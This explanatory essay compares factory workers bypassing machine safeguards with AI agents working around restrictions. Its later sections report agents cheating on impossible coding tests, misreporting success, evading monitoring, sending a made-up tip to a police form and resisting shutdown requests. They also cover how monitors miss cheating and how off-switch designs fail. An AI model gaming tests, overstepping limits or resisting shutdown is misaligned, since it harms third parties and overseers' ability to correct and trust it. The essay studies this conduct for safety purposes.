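- disable all other modes, so that nobody can start automatic running
- allow dangerous movements only while someone keeps hold of a control
- allow them only in conditions of reduced risk, and prevent hazards from linked sequences of movements
- prevent anyone from setting off a dangerous movement by acting on the machine's sensors, even by accident.

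The last condition covers cases like a sleeve passing in front of a workpiece sensor, which could make the machine start on a part that isn't there. If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the manufacturer must make the area safe for the work another way. Operators must also be able to control the moving parts from where they are adjusting them.

A special mode fails if it doesn't suit the task. The lathe had a setting mode, but it turned the spindle too slowly for polishing, so operators bypassed the safeguard. A designer who watches operators polish a part can choose a speed that works. A faster spindle is more dangerous, though, so the machine may need a small local guard or a tool that keeps the operator's fingers away.

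A mode that works well with the door open may also tempt operators to use it for production. At a quarter of normal speed they have little reason to, because a one-minute cut takes four minutes and leaving the door open saves only a few seconds. The temptation grows as the mode gets faster, and the tasks that most need a special mode may be the ones that need speed.

Requiring the operator to keep squeezing a switch helps here, because it leaves only one hand free and prevents the operator from leaving the machine to run by itself. An enabling device is harder to tape down than an ordinary push button, because the tape has to hold it exactly halfway. The Regulation also lets manufacturers restrict a mode to certain categories of operator, for example with a personal key or code. That keeps untrained people out, but a setter with the right key can still use the mode to make parts.

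The German cases can't show how often operators misuse setting mode to make parts, because the inspectors were looking for bypassed safeguards and this misuse doesn't necessarily involve bypassing one.

### Protection that needs no effort

Light curtains suit work in which the operator reaches in for every part. If an operator loads 400 parts a shift and takes three seconds each time to open and close a guard door, the door takes up 20 minutes of the shift, all of which a bypass would save. A light curtain has no door to open, so it adds no time if the machine stands still between parts anyway. This may be why, in the later German survey, only about a third as many respondents reported frequent bypassing of protective devices as of movable guards.

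A light curtain loses this advantage when the operator has to reach in while the machine is moving, because every reach stops the machine. At the Quebec company with the jamming conveyor, workers bypassed the light curtain on a machine that wrapped bags in plastic, though not during cleaning or maintenance. The safety practitioner noted that the work required reaching into the danger zone several times and that the curtain left too little space. The practitioner also marked the curtain as reducing the view, which is unlikely for beams of light, so the listed reasons need some caution.

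Light curtains also can't hold back flying chips or coolant, and their distance from the danger point can itself be a nuisance, as it can with two-hand controls. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* reports that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on these distances, raises the allowance for two-hand controls without a cover from 250 to 550 millimetres. For a hand speed of 1.6 metres a second and a stopping time of a quarter of a second, the minimum distance rises from

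(1.6 × 0.25) + 0.25 = 0.65 metres

to 0.95 metres. The larger distance is safer, but an operator who loads parts by hand has to reach or step 30 centimetres further for every one of them.

An airbag protects drivers without requiring them to do anything. When a sensor detects a crash, it sets off an inflator that fills the bag within a fraction of a second. The airbag causes no delay or discomfort in ordinary driving, so drivers gain nothing by disabling it. This is a large part of its advantage over the 1974 seat-belt interlock.

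American airbags of the early 1990s had to protect adults who wore no seat belt, so they inflated with enough force to kill some children and small adults sitting close to them. The people at risk had a good reason to disable the airbag. From 1998, NHTSA let them apply for an on-off switch, a kind of authorised bypass. Carmakers also reduced the force of inflation, which addressed the reason for disabling the airbag.

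### Machines that can't work without the safeguard

An interlock often makes a machine depend only on a signal that the protection is in place. A bridged door switch sends the same signal as a closed door, so the machine runs just as well without the protection. The design is harder to bypass if the machine needs the protection itself to work.

The automatic air brake on trains comes close to removing the reason to bypass. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train and fills a reservoir on each vehicle. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each vehicle lets air from the reservoir push the brakes on, so they apply by themselves if a hose bursts or the train breaks in two. To get the train moving again, the driver normally restores the pressure, which releases the brakes and refills the reservoirs for the next stop.

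Air brakes still have weak points. The reservoirs can leak while a train stands unattended, so the crew has to apply handbrakes as well. Vehicles also have valves for letting the air out by hand, because railway workers need to release the brakes when no locomotive is attached. In 1988, a commuter train's brakes locked after its driver had closed a valve in the pipe by mistake. He and the guard thought there was a fault and let the air out by hand. The train set off with most of its brakes out of action and hit another train at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, killing 56 people.

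A simpler example is a tool that fires nails or bolts into a surface. The European Union's Regulation requires a device that prevents firing unless the user presses the tool against the material, in the correct position and with enough pressure. A user normally has to put the tool against a plank to nail it anyway, so the safe condition is already part of the job. Users have more reason to disable the device if they are firing hundreds of nails and want to go faster.

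Trapped keys use the same principle, and the gate may have no switch to bridge. But operators still have a reason to bypass them, because they have to carry the key back and forth for every jam and a spare key would save time. ISO counts uncontrolled spare and master keys among the readily available objects people use to bypass interlocks. A master key is particularly useful because it opens several locks with different codes.

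The Regulation also requires a version of the American seat-belt interlock. A mobile machine with a significant risk of rolling or tipping over must not be able to move unless the driver uses the restraint. As with the 1974 cars, the machine needs only a signal that the driver is wearing the belt, so buckling it behind the driver's back may be enough to let the machine move. The restraint must also not restrict the movements the driver needs for the work, which leaves less reason to disable it. Drivers who climb in and out fifty times a day may still find it a nuisance.

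### The jamming machine after a redesign

The earlier example of a machine that jams twelve times a shift shows how much a redesign can change. Suppose an engineer reshapes the feed so that the machine jams only twice a shift, and adds a slow mode for pulling out the stuck part. Clearing a jam still takes a minute with the interlock bypassed, but the safe method now takes only 15 seconds longer. **As before, the figures are illustrative.**

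| Jams a shift | Extra time for the safe method, per jam | Time a bypass saves, per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 2 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 15 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |

The new feed reduces the incentive to bypass by a factor of six and the new mode by a factor of twelve, for a combined factor of 72. Over a year of 220 shifts, a bypass would save less than two hours instead of 132.

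If operators keep bypassing the interlock, reducing jams still lowers their risk, but the slow mode doesn't help those who don't use it. With fewer jams, they would reach into the machine 440 times a year instead of 2,640, and their yearly chance of injury would fall from 2.6% to about 0.4%.

The redesign also makes barriers to bypassing more effective. If a coded, hidden switch raised the time needed for a bypass to three hours, the operator would need 360 shifts to recover that time, compared with five before the redesign. This is a good reason for ISO's order of steps.

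An operator who follows the rules now has 477.5 minutes for production in an eight-hour shift, more than the 468 that the bypass used to allow. The operator can therefore meet a production target safely, even if a manager based it on output with the bypass.

Losing half a minute a shift is still a small reason to bypass the interlock. Some operators may also keep the bypass out of habit, or because they want a better view of the work. Someone has to remove the old bypass, since operators save no effort by removing it themselves.

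### What researchers have measured

Direct evidence that such designs reduce bypassing is hard to find. The German and Quebec studies each recorded bypassing at one point in time, so neither can show whether bypassing fell after somebody improved a machine. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes the examples of good design, checklists and training material that followed the first German survey. The second survey can't show whether these measures worked, because its figures aren't comparable with those of the first.

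The comparisons of smoke alarms in Washington State and seat-belt systems in 1975 cars come closest to testing such designs. In both, people were less likely to disable the less troublesome device. The smoke alarm evidence is stronger because researchers assigned the alarms at random. Neither comparison involved a production target or a task that was impossible with the safeguard working.

There is more evidence about injuries. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures, found in searches that ended in July 2015. Engineering changes reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when they did not require a "decision-to-use" at the workplace. For example, a catheter that covers its own needle after use does not rely on a nurse to activate the cover. General coaching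 and safety training were less effective, and they conclude that training doesn't work without other measures.

These results support changing the machine before trying to change the operator. But Dyreborg and colleagues rated only about a third of the studies as high quality, and their engineering category includes very different measures. They also counted injuries rather than bypasses, so the results don't show whether a new machine injures fewer people because nobody bypasses its guard or because a bypass is less dangerous.

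### Risk compensation

Safer equipment can make people less careful, which researchers call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. In a later experiment in Munich, observers found that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks than those without, and the two groups had about the same number of accidents.

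Whether this happens probably depends on whether people notice the protection. Anti-lock brakes let a driver stop where the car would otherwise skid, and the driver soon learns this. An airbag doesn't change how the car feels. Similarly, the workers who pumped lime into Mond's columns had no new protection to rely on, but an operator running a machine in slow mode can see that it is slow and may put a hand closer to it.

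The size of the effect matters too. If a safeguard reduces the risk of each exposure by a share *r*, people have to expose themselves

1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

times as often to cancel the benefit. For a safeguard that halves the risk, that means twice as often, and for one that removes 90% of it, ten times. Operators of the redesigned machine can't clear more jams than occur, so they would have to take greater risks during each one. This is possible, for example if they stop watching the part they are pulling out. A designer can check for it by watching people use the new mode before the machine goes on sale.

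### Who pays for a redesign

Much of the benefit of a redesign may not appear in the firm's accounts. Suppose changing the jamming machine costs €10,000, an hour of production is worth €60, and the machine runs one shift a day. If operators have been following the rules, the redesign saves 45.5 minutes a shift, or about 167 hours a year. That time is worth €10,000, so the change pays for itself in a year.

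If operators have been bypassing the interlock, jams already take only 12 minutes a shift, and the redesign saves 9.5 of them. That is worth about €2,100 a year, so the redesign would take nearly five years to pay for itself. Because the bypass has already raised output, a manager who compares output before and after the redesign will see little reason to pay for it. But if the manager also counts injuries, and an injury costs the firm €100,000, avoiding a 2.6% yearly chance of one is worth another €2,600 a year, which cuts the payback time to just over two years.

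Kletz found that even large savings did not always persuade firms. Higee could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, but this equipment is a small part of a project's total cost. Project managers did not want to risk a delay for a small percentage saving, and many operating managers doubted that its rotating equipment would be reliable. Kletz thought that companies should each buy one or two units to gain experience and cover any unexpected costs centrally, but he noted that companies organised into separate businesses might have no central department to pay these costs.

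Changes are usually cheaper at the design stage, when moving an adjustment screw outside the guard may only mean altering a drawing. But the manufacturer then pays for the change, while the customer gets most of the benefit. Buyers can correct this by asking about jams and setting before they order, and are more likely to ask if their operators have told them about the problems.

### Standards and law at the end of 2026

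The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses both the means of bypassing and the motive. Guards must not be easy to bypass, but they must also obstruct the view of the process as little as possible and allow tool changes and maintenance, if possible without removing the guard or disabling the protective device. Machines must also collect evidence of any intervention in their software, which should help reveal software bypasses, the kind inspectors find hardest to see.

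The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who follows an EU-listed standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed the current interlock standard under the old Directive. It also repeals the whole list when the Regulation takes over, so this listing lasts less than five months.

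| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2024 | ISO publishes the third edition of ISO 14119 |
| March 2025 | European standards bodies adopt it as EN ISO 14119:2025 |
| June 2026 | They publish amendment A11, which is editorial |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment to the Machinery Regulation enters into force |
| 7 September 2026 | The Commission lists EN ISO 14119:2025 with A11 under the old Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Regulation replaces the Directive, and the old list lapses |

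In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing the first list of standards under the Regulation and called it a priority, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). While the interlock standard is unlisted, manufacturers can still follow it, but they have to show for themselves that the result meets the Regulation.

The July 2026 amendment concerns AI that affects a machine's safety, such as a vision system that detects people. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add requirements for such systems to the Regulation, in place of those in the EU's AI Act. The amendment did not postpone the January date.

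The interlock standard covers only devices on guards. ISO 13849-1, which applies to control systems more generally, includes a clause headed "Minimizing motivation to defeat safety functions" (ISO, 2023). The clause extends the idea to functions such as a speed limit or a light curtain's stop signal. Fortress, a supplier of safety equipment for automated machines, describes these requirements as an addition to the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *A new edition of EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023) also lists ergonomic design among the main changes.

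A manufacturer can't rely on the interlock standard alone. ISO gives precedence to standards for particular types of machine, such as presses. The table that links the European edition to the Directive also leaves out the rule on selecting operating modes, so a manufacturer who adds a setting mode must show by other means that the mode meets that rule.

These rules mainly affect new machines, because manufacturers have to meet them before they sell a machine or put it into service. A firm whose twenty-year-old lathe turns too slowly for polishing will get a better setting mode only if it replaces the lathe or pays somebody to modify it.

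## AI agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in tests and in the company's own use. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The report describes four kinds of action: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting past the limits on its own web-fetching tool.

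Claude's workarounds affected other people, as a nurse's do when she skips a bar-code check, whereas a machine operator who bypasses a guard mainly endangers himself. The Philadelphia police, for example, received a made-up tip through their online form. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works reliably.

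The cases don't show how often agents work around restrictions. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not disclose the number of incidents, how many transcripts it had reviewed, or the share of runs affected. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as some it had already reported, found none, and then widened the search to milder ones.

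### How much models differ

Gray Swan, a security startup, published comparable rates in December 2026. It gives AI agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat to complete them. Cheating includes fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

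Gray Swan averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. These are five of the 20 models it tested, with the figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the last one, from Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
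| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In Gray Swan's scenarios, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra would reduce cheating from about 63 runs in 100 to fewer than one. The tasks are the same, so the difference must come from the models. Even the three Google models differ widely in how often they cheat. In factories and on the steam locomotive Tangmere, by contrast, replacing one person would probably have changed little, because others did the same thing.

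The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller differences in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates for five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests. They ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI and Gray Swan used different tasks and models, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

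One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. The model kept trying, and its attempts reached far enough outside the test to trigger a security alert, though they did no damage. Its situation resembles that of a worker who can't do the job within the rules, but a single incident can't show whether the model would have followed the rules if the task had been possible.

### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

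*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this situation on purpose. Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that compare its results with the expected ones. The researchers took existing coding tasks and changed some tests to contradict the written specification. The specification might require a function to return 4, while the test passed only if it returned 5.

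They told the agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Passing the tests therefore meant breaking the instructions, so the share of tasks an agent passed was its cheating rate. To make sure that the tasks really were impossible, the researchers checked that the known correct solution failed the altered tests, and so did the original code with no changes. (They could do this only for the larger of their two sets of tasks, which came from real software projects.)

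One set had 349 tasks, each in two versions. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks when one expected test result was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On a smaller, separate set of 103 short programming problems, it cheated on 2.9% when one expected result was wrong.

The instruction to stop was also flawed, because an agent could report that a test was wrong but couldn't end the task by doing so. It had to complete a fixed number of turns, and after each failed attempt it received a message about which tests had failed. This was a little like the case of the lathe operator whose setting mode was too slow for polishing, since the rules allowed only an action that the equipment didn't support.

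### A way to stop

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a set phrase asking for a person to intervene, which ended the run immediately. The table shows cheating rates on the project tasks with contradictory tests.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser instructions, no exit | 66% | n/a | 55% |
| Instructions to stop if a test is wrong, no exit | 54% | 49% | 50% |
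| The same instructions with an exit | 9% | 12% | much smaller effect |

For OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the exit reduced cheating far more than the instruction alone. A fall from 54% to 9% on 349 tasks means about 157 fewer cases of cheating.

A run that ends early gives the agent fewer chances to cheat, but this probably explains little of the 45-point fall. In a separate comparison, allowing several attempts instead of one raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. The exit also came with an extra instruction to look for errors, which may have reduced cheating by itself, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the exit.

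The exit resembles a fault-clearing mode because it gives the agent a permitted action at the point where it would otherwise break a rule. But a fault-clearing mode lets the operator finish the job safely, whereas these coding tasks are impossible to solve. A closer equivalent is letting an operator stop the machine and call maintenance without missing the day's target.

Without an exit, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated about as often as o3. Adding an exit changed its cheating rate much less than it changed o3's, so the lack of one can't have been Opus 4.1's main reason for cheating. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the difference.

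An exit can also lead an agent to stop when nothing is wrong. In the experiment, the exit slightly reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents solved. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 tasks contain a contradictory test and that the agent gives up on 1% of the 980 sound tasks. At GPT-5's cheating rates of 54% without an exit and 9% with one, the exit would prevent about nine cases of cheating, but people would have to look at about ten sound tasks unnecessarily. Preventing nine cases may be well worth ten needless stops, but people may start ignoring the agent's requests if they find that many are false alarms.

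### Hiding or locking the tests

The researchers also tried barriers. Hiding the tests from the agents cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. A machine guard that blocks the operator's view similarly makes ordinary work harder.

Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of this loss. It worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, though agents could still cheat in other ways. For that model, this barrier seems to have reduced cheating more than the exit did, the opposite of what ISO's order of steps would suggest. Unlike many barriers, locking a file also doesn't slow an honest agent's work.

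### Targets, repeated failure and pressure

A production target can push workers to bypass a guard, and *ImpossibleBench* came close to removing such a target for AI agents in one comparison. On the short programming problems with contradictory tests, it told some agents to follow the specification "and pass all tests" and left those words out for others. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the problems either way. Perhaps the models treated passing the tests as the goal even when the instruction didn't mention it. The rates were also so high that a stated target had little room to raise them.

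Telling the models to stop when a test was wrong made much more difference on these short problems, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the project tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. A developer who tested the wording only on short problems would have greatly overestimated its effect on project tasks.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that models are more inclined to cheat after failing to pass honestly, which would explain why cheating rose from 33% to 38% when agents had several attempts. The extra attempts also raised honest success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, so a developer who removed them would lose some useful work.

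The agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of harder tasks, the opposite of what one would expect if difficulty created pressure to cheat. The researchers suggest that a difficult task may take longer to understand, even for an agent that is only looking for a shortcut. Similarly, hiding a switch well makes a bypass take longer without making the job any easier.

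None of these comparisons varied a deadline, but there is some evidence from inside a model about the effect of pressure. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes tests of an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they labelled "desperation". This activity rose under pressure and made cheating more likely. The label doesn't mean that the model felt desperate, and developers can't use the result to predict how much cheating a tighter deadline would cause. A better test would give the same agent the same task with different deadlines and a working exit, and count how often it cheated.

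### Newer models and real work

GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 are 2025 models that now have successors. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but Gray Swan measured its lowest cheating rate in one of the most capable models of late 2026. The newer figures from Gray Swan and AISI measure how often models cheat, but not how much an exit would reduce cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding and other computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The experiment varies how much the instructions reveal about the loophole, to test whether instructions can also prevent cheating they don't anticipate. This matters because a developer who adds a rule after each incident may forbid only the last workaround, as managers often do after an accident.

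Developers don't normally set impossible tasks on purpose. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success and severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions each, or some 170 sessions. In some cases an agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do something and then did it anyway, which looks more like a violation than a slip in the terms used for workers.

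Another figure seems far lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long session may contain hundreds. If a session had 200, and each had a 0.01% chance of a workaround, then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2%

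of sessions would contain one. The two figures cover different models and different behaviour, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that a tiny rate per completion need not mean a tiny rate per session.

Monitoring also misses some cheating. When Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors, the models caught 86 to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the project tasks. One agent claimed that its cheating kept the code compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted the excuse. A firm that relied on such a monitor would underestimate cheating most on complicated work, which is also the hardest for people to check.

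### Similar behaviour, different causes

An operator may bypass a guard to finish sooner or make the work less tiring. An AI agent has no workday to finish, but developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. If a workaround earns the same reward as an honest solution, training can make workarounds more common.

This partly resembles the case of an operator who clears a thousand jams unharmed and comes to see the bypass as normal. In both cases, the shortcut becomes a habit because it works. But the operator also knows they could lose a hand, and can complain to a supervisor about the machine. An agent may have learned its habit on different tasks, long before it encountered the restriction. There is also evidence that penalising the misbehaviour developers can see may teach a model to hide it.

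In the more serious cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed earlier in 2026, the models seem to have been narrowly pursuing their assigned tasks. Anthropic says that they never abandoned their exercises to pursue another aim, and never tried to hide what they had done. In some cases they attempted to stop the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

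According to 茄子, AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive. It thinks the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable the model is. This affects how far the factory remedies carry over. A faster fault-clearing mode will save time for almost any operator, because they all face the same delay. But an exit that worked for GPT-5 did much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so developers need to test it again on each new model.

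## Building an AI with no reason to bypass its safeguards

An exit gives an AI agent a permitted action to take when it meets a restriction. Yudkowsky would start earlier, with the goals that make the restriction an obstacle. Under his non-adversarial principle, designers should make sure that an advanced AI and the people who run it never come into conflict before they think about barriers.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, from a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, applies the principle to an off switch. A designer's first thought might be how to guard the switch so that the AI can't destroy it. Yudkowsky would have the designer ask first how to build an AI that wants the switch to exist. ("Want" is shorthand for the outcomes that an AI's design leads it to pursue. It doesn't imply feelings.)

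### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes three ways to keep an AI from doing harm, using internet access as the example.

- **Directing** means giving the AI goals that lead it to use the internet well.
- **Limiting** means building an AI that doesn't think or act in areas its designers haven't approved. If somebody connects it to the internet by accident, it does nothing with the connection.
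- **Opposing** means assuming that the AI would do harm if it could, and stopping it. Its designers might keep its computers off every network and put them in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on directing and limiting an AI, with opposition only as a fallback. He compares opposition to the concrete containment around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, not so that they can allow a meltdown. Likewise, designers should keep an unfinished AI off the internet and still design it as if it will get access anyway. If it ever tries to escape, they should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

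This ranking makes sense because an AI with a goal searches for actions that will achieve it. Designers who rely on a barrier have to block every route around it in advance, and a capable AI may consider routes they never imagined.

### The argument from factories

The industrial evidence seems to support the same order of work, which is also the order of steps in ISO's interlock standard. As an argument about AI, it goes like this:

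1. People bypass safeguards when they gain by it.
2. Barriers alone fail while the gain remains.
3. Designers can remove the gain.
4. AI agents are like workers in these respects.
5. Designers should therefore shape an AI's goals first and add barriers second.

The first premise holds up well for workers, except those who keep a bypass in place out of habit. But a worker's motive is usually the inconvenience of one task, such as losing 36 minutes a shift to jams, and the same worker also wants to avoid injury. Once a redesign makes the safe method nearly as quick, the wish to avoid injury is usually enough to make the worker choose it.

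An AI agent cannot be physically injured the way a machine operator can. Its safeguards mostly protect other people, so it has no stake in them unless its developers give it one.

The second premise is too strong even for factories and cars. About half of the owners of 1974 cars did not bypass the seat-belt interlock, and a well-hidden switch stops most people who would save only a few minutes a month by bypassing it. The case against relying on barriers is stronger for AI, because a program can try more often. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. A fitter who tries ten times has about a 0.1% chance of getting through, while a program that tries 10,000 times has about a 63% chance.

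However, a log may record the program's failed attempts. If a monitor stops the program after the first hundred, its chance of success falls to 1%. In *ImpossibleBench*, too, locking the test files seems to have reduced one model's cheating more than an exit did. A participant in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a 2011 forum discussion, argued that designers should ask how much a safeguard changes the probability of disaster rather than whether it makes an AI completely safe. That seems a better way to judge barriers than claiming that they all fail.

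Removing the gain from bypassing a safeguard, the third premise, is hardest to carry over to AI when the safeguard is an off switch. On the jamming machine, a new operating mode cut the time needed to follow the rule from three minutes to 15 seconds. Switching off an AI agent ends its task altogether, and improving the switch won't change that.

### Why an AI might resist being switched off

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument about shutdown to Stephen Omohundro, who listed self-preservation among such goals in 2008. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it doesn't fear death.

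In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) thinks this argument leaves out too much. An AI may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, may conflict with staying on. A catastrophe would also set back most goals, so an AI about to cause one might have good reason to stop. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong.

Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers from what it prefers once somebody has asked it to do otherwise. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to finish its work, but prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

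He is right that the coffee argument has little bearing on an AI with several goals. But designers are still trying to build an AI that respects people's wishes strongly enough to stop, so they can't assume they already have one. He is also mainly concerned with shutdown in the face of an existential catastrophe, and an agent that ignores a stop request can do plenty of harm short of that.

### Tests of shutdown requests

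In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad summarises, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Instructing them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down, which suggests that conflicting instructions had caused much of it.

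Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more varied work in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off a recording of an agent's session, inserted a message telling it to stop, and observed how each model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the operator's digital signature. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, and six wordings and ten positions of the stop message.

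The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Some of the reasons they gave resemble those of factory operators. In 14.4% of the failures on software repairs, the models mentioned that the work was nearly finished, and in 12% they gave the task priority. In about half, they gave no reason. One model, told to stop because it had almost used up its budget, treated this as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

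These are stated reasons, and another model sorted them into categories, so they don't establish why the agents carried on. On the software repairs, failures to stop rose from 0.3% to 1.2% as the session went on, as one would expect if agents wanted to finish. But on the command-line tasks, failures peaked around the middle and then fell.

The signature check made a big difference. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks, including a separate test in which the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the agent read.

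| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If an agent can't check who sent a message, ignoring it isn't necessarily misbehavior, because anyone might have written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request and most of the fake ones. When Fable 5 could check the sender, it stopped every time. Designers can largely remove doubt as a reason for ignoring a request, much as they can reduce false alarms.

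In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures, or roughly 180 cases in 21,000 tests, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues recorded whether agents stopped working when told to. The coffee argument is about agents sabotaging a switch, which these agents didn't have.

### Shaping goals

AI developers have an advantage over employers here because they can train the agent itself. An employer hires people who already have their own wishes, and can change only their machines, training and pay. Developers can run an AI through thousands of tasks, change what they don't like and install the corrected version everywhere. The gap between the models that cheated least and most often in Gray Swan's tests suggests how much training can matter.

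Developers reward behaviour, and they can't read off the goals that result. A 2011 forum discussion compares two businessmen in a country that takes half their earnings in tax. One wants only money and sets up a legal tax shelter. The other likes paying tax because it helps the country, so he doesn't look for one. If no shelters existed, the two might file identical returns, and the tax office couldn't tell them apart. Similarly, developers who have seen an AI only in situations with no way round a rule may not be able to tell whether it would bypass the rule if it could.

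Tests are less useful if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Biyani and colleagues used real developer conversations partly for this reason. Outside judges were less likely to recognise these conversations as tests than ones built from standard benchmarks.

Researchers also disagree about whether good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assumed that an AI is equally likely to learn any of the goals that would have earned it the highest score in training. They showed that most of those goals can give the AI reason to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad rejects the assumption because models learn general lessons. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. But he accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests,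 and that adding more could make an AI safer.

Writing the right goal is difficult even on paper. For a shutdown button, the AI has to want the button to exist and to work, and to stop when somebody presses it. It must also not try to influence whether they press it. Arbital describes how simple attempts to add these wishes one at a time go wrong:

- If the AI wants a button to exist, it may still want nobody to press it.
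- If it wants people to press the button whenever they choose to, it may try to change what they choose.
- If it wants to shut down after someone presses the button, it may first build another program to finish the job.
- If designers try to stop it from thinking about the button, it may work out that there is one, because an accurate picture of the world includes it.

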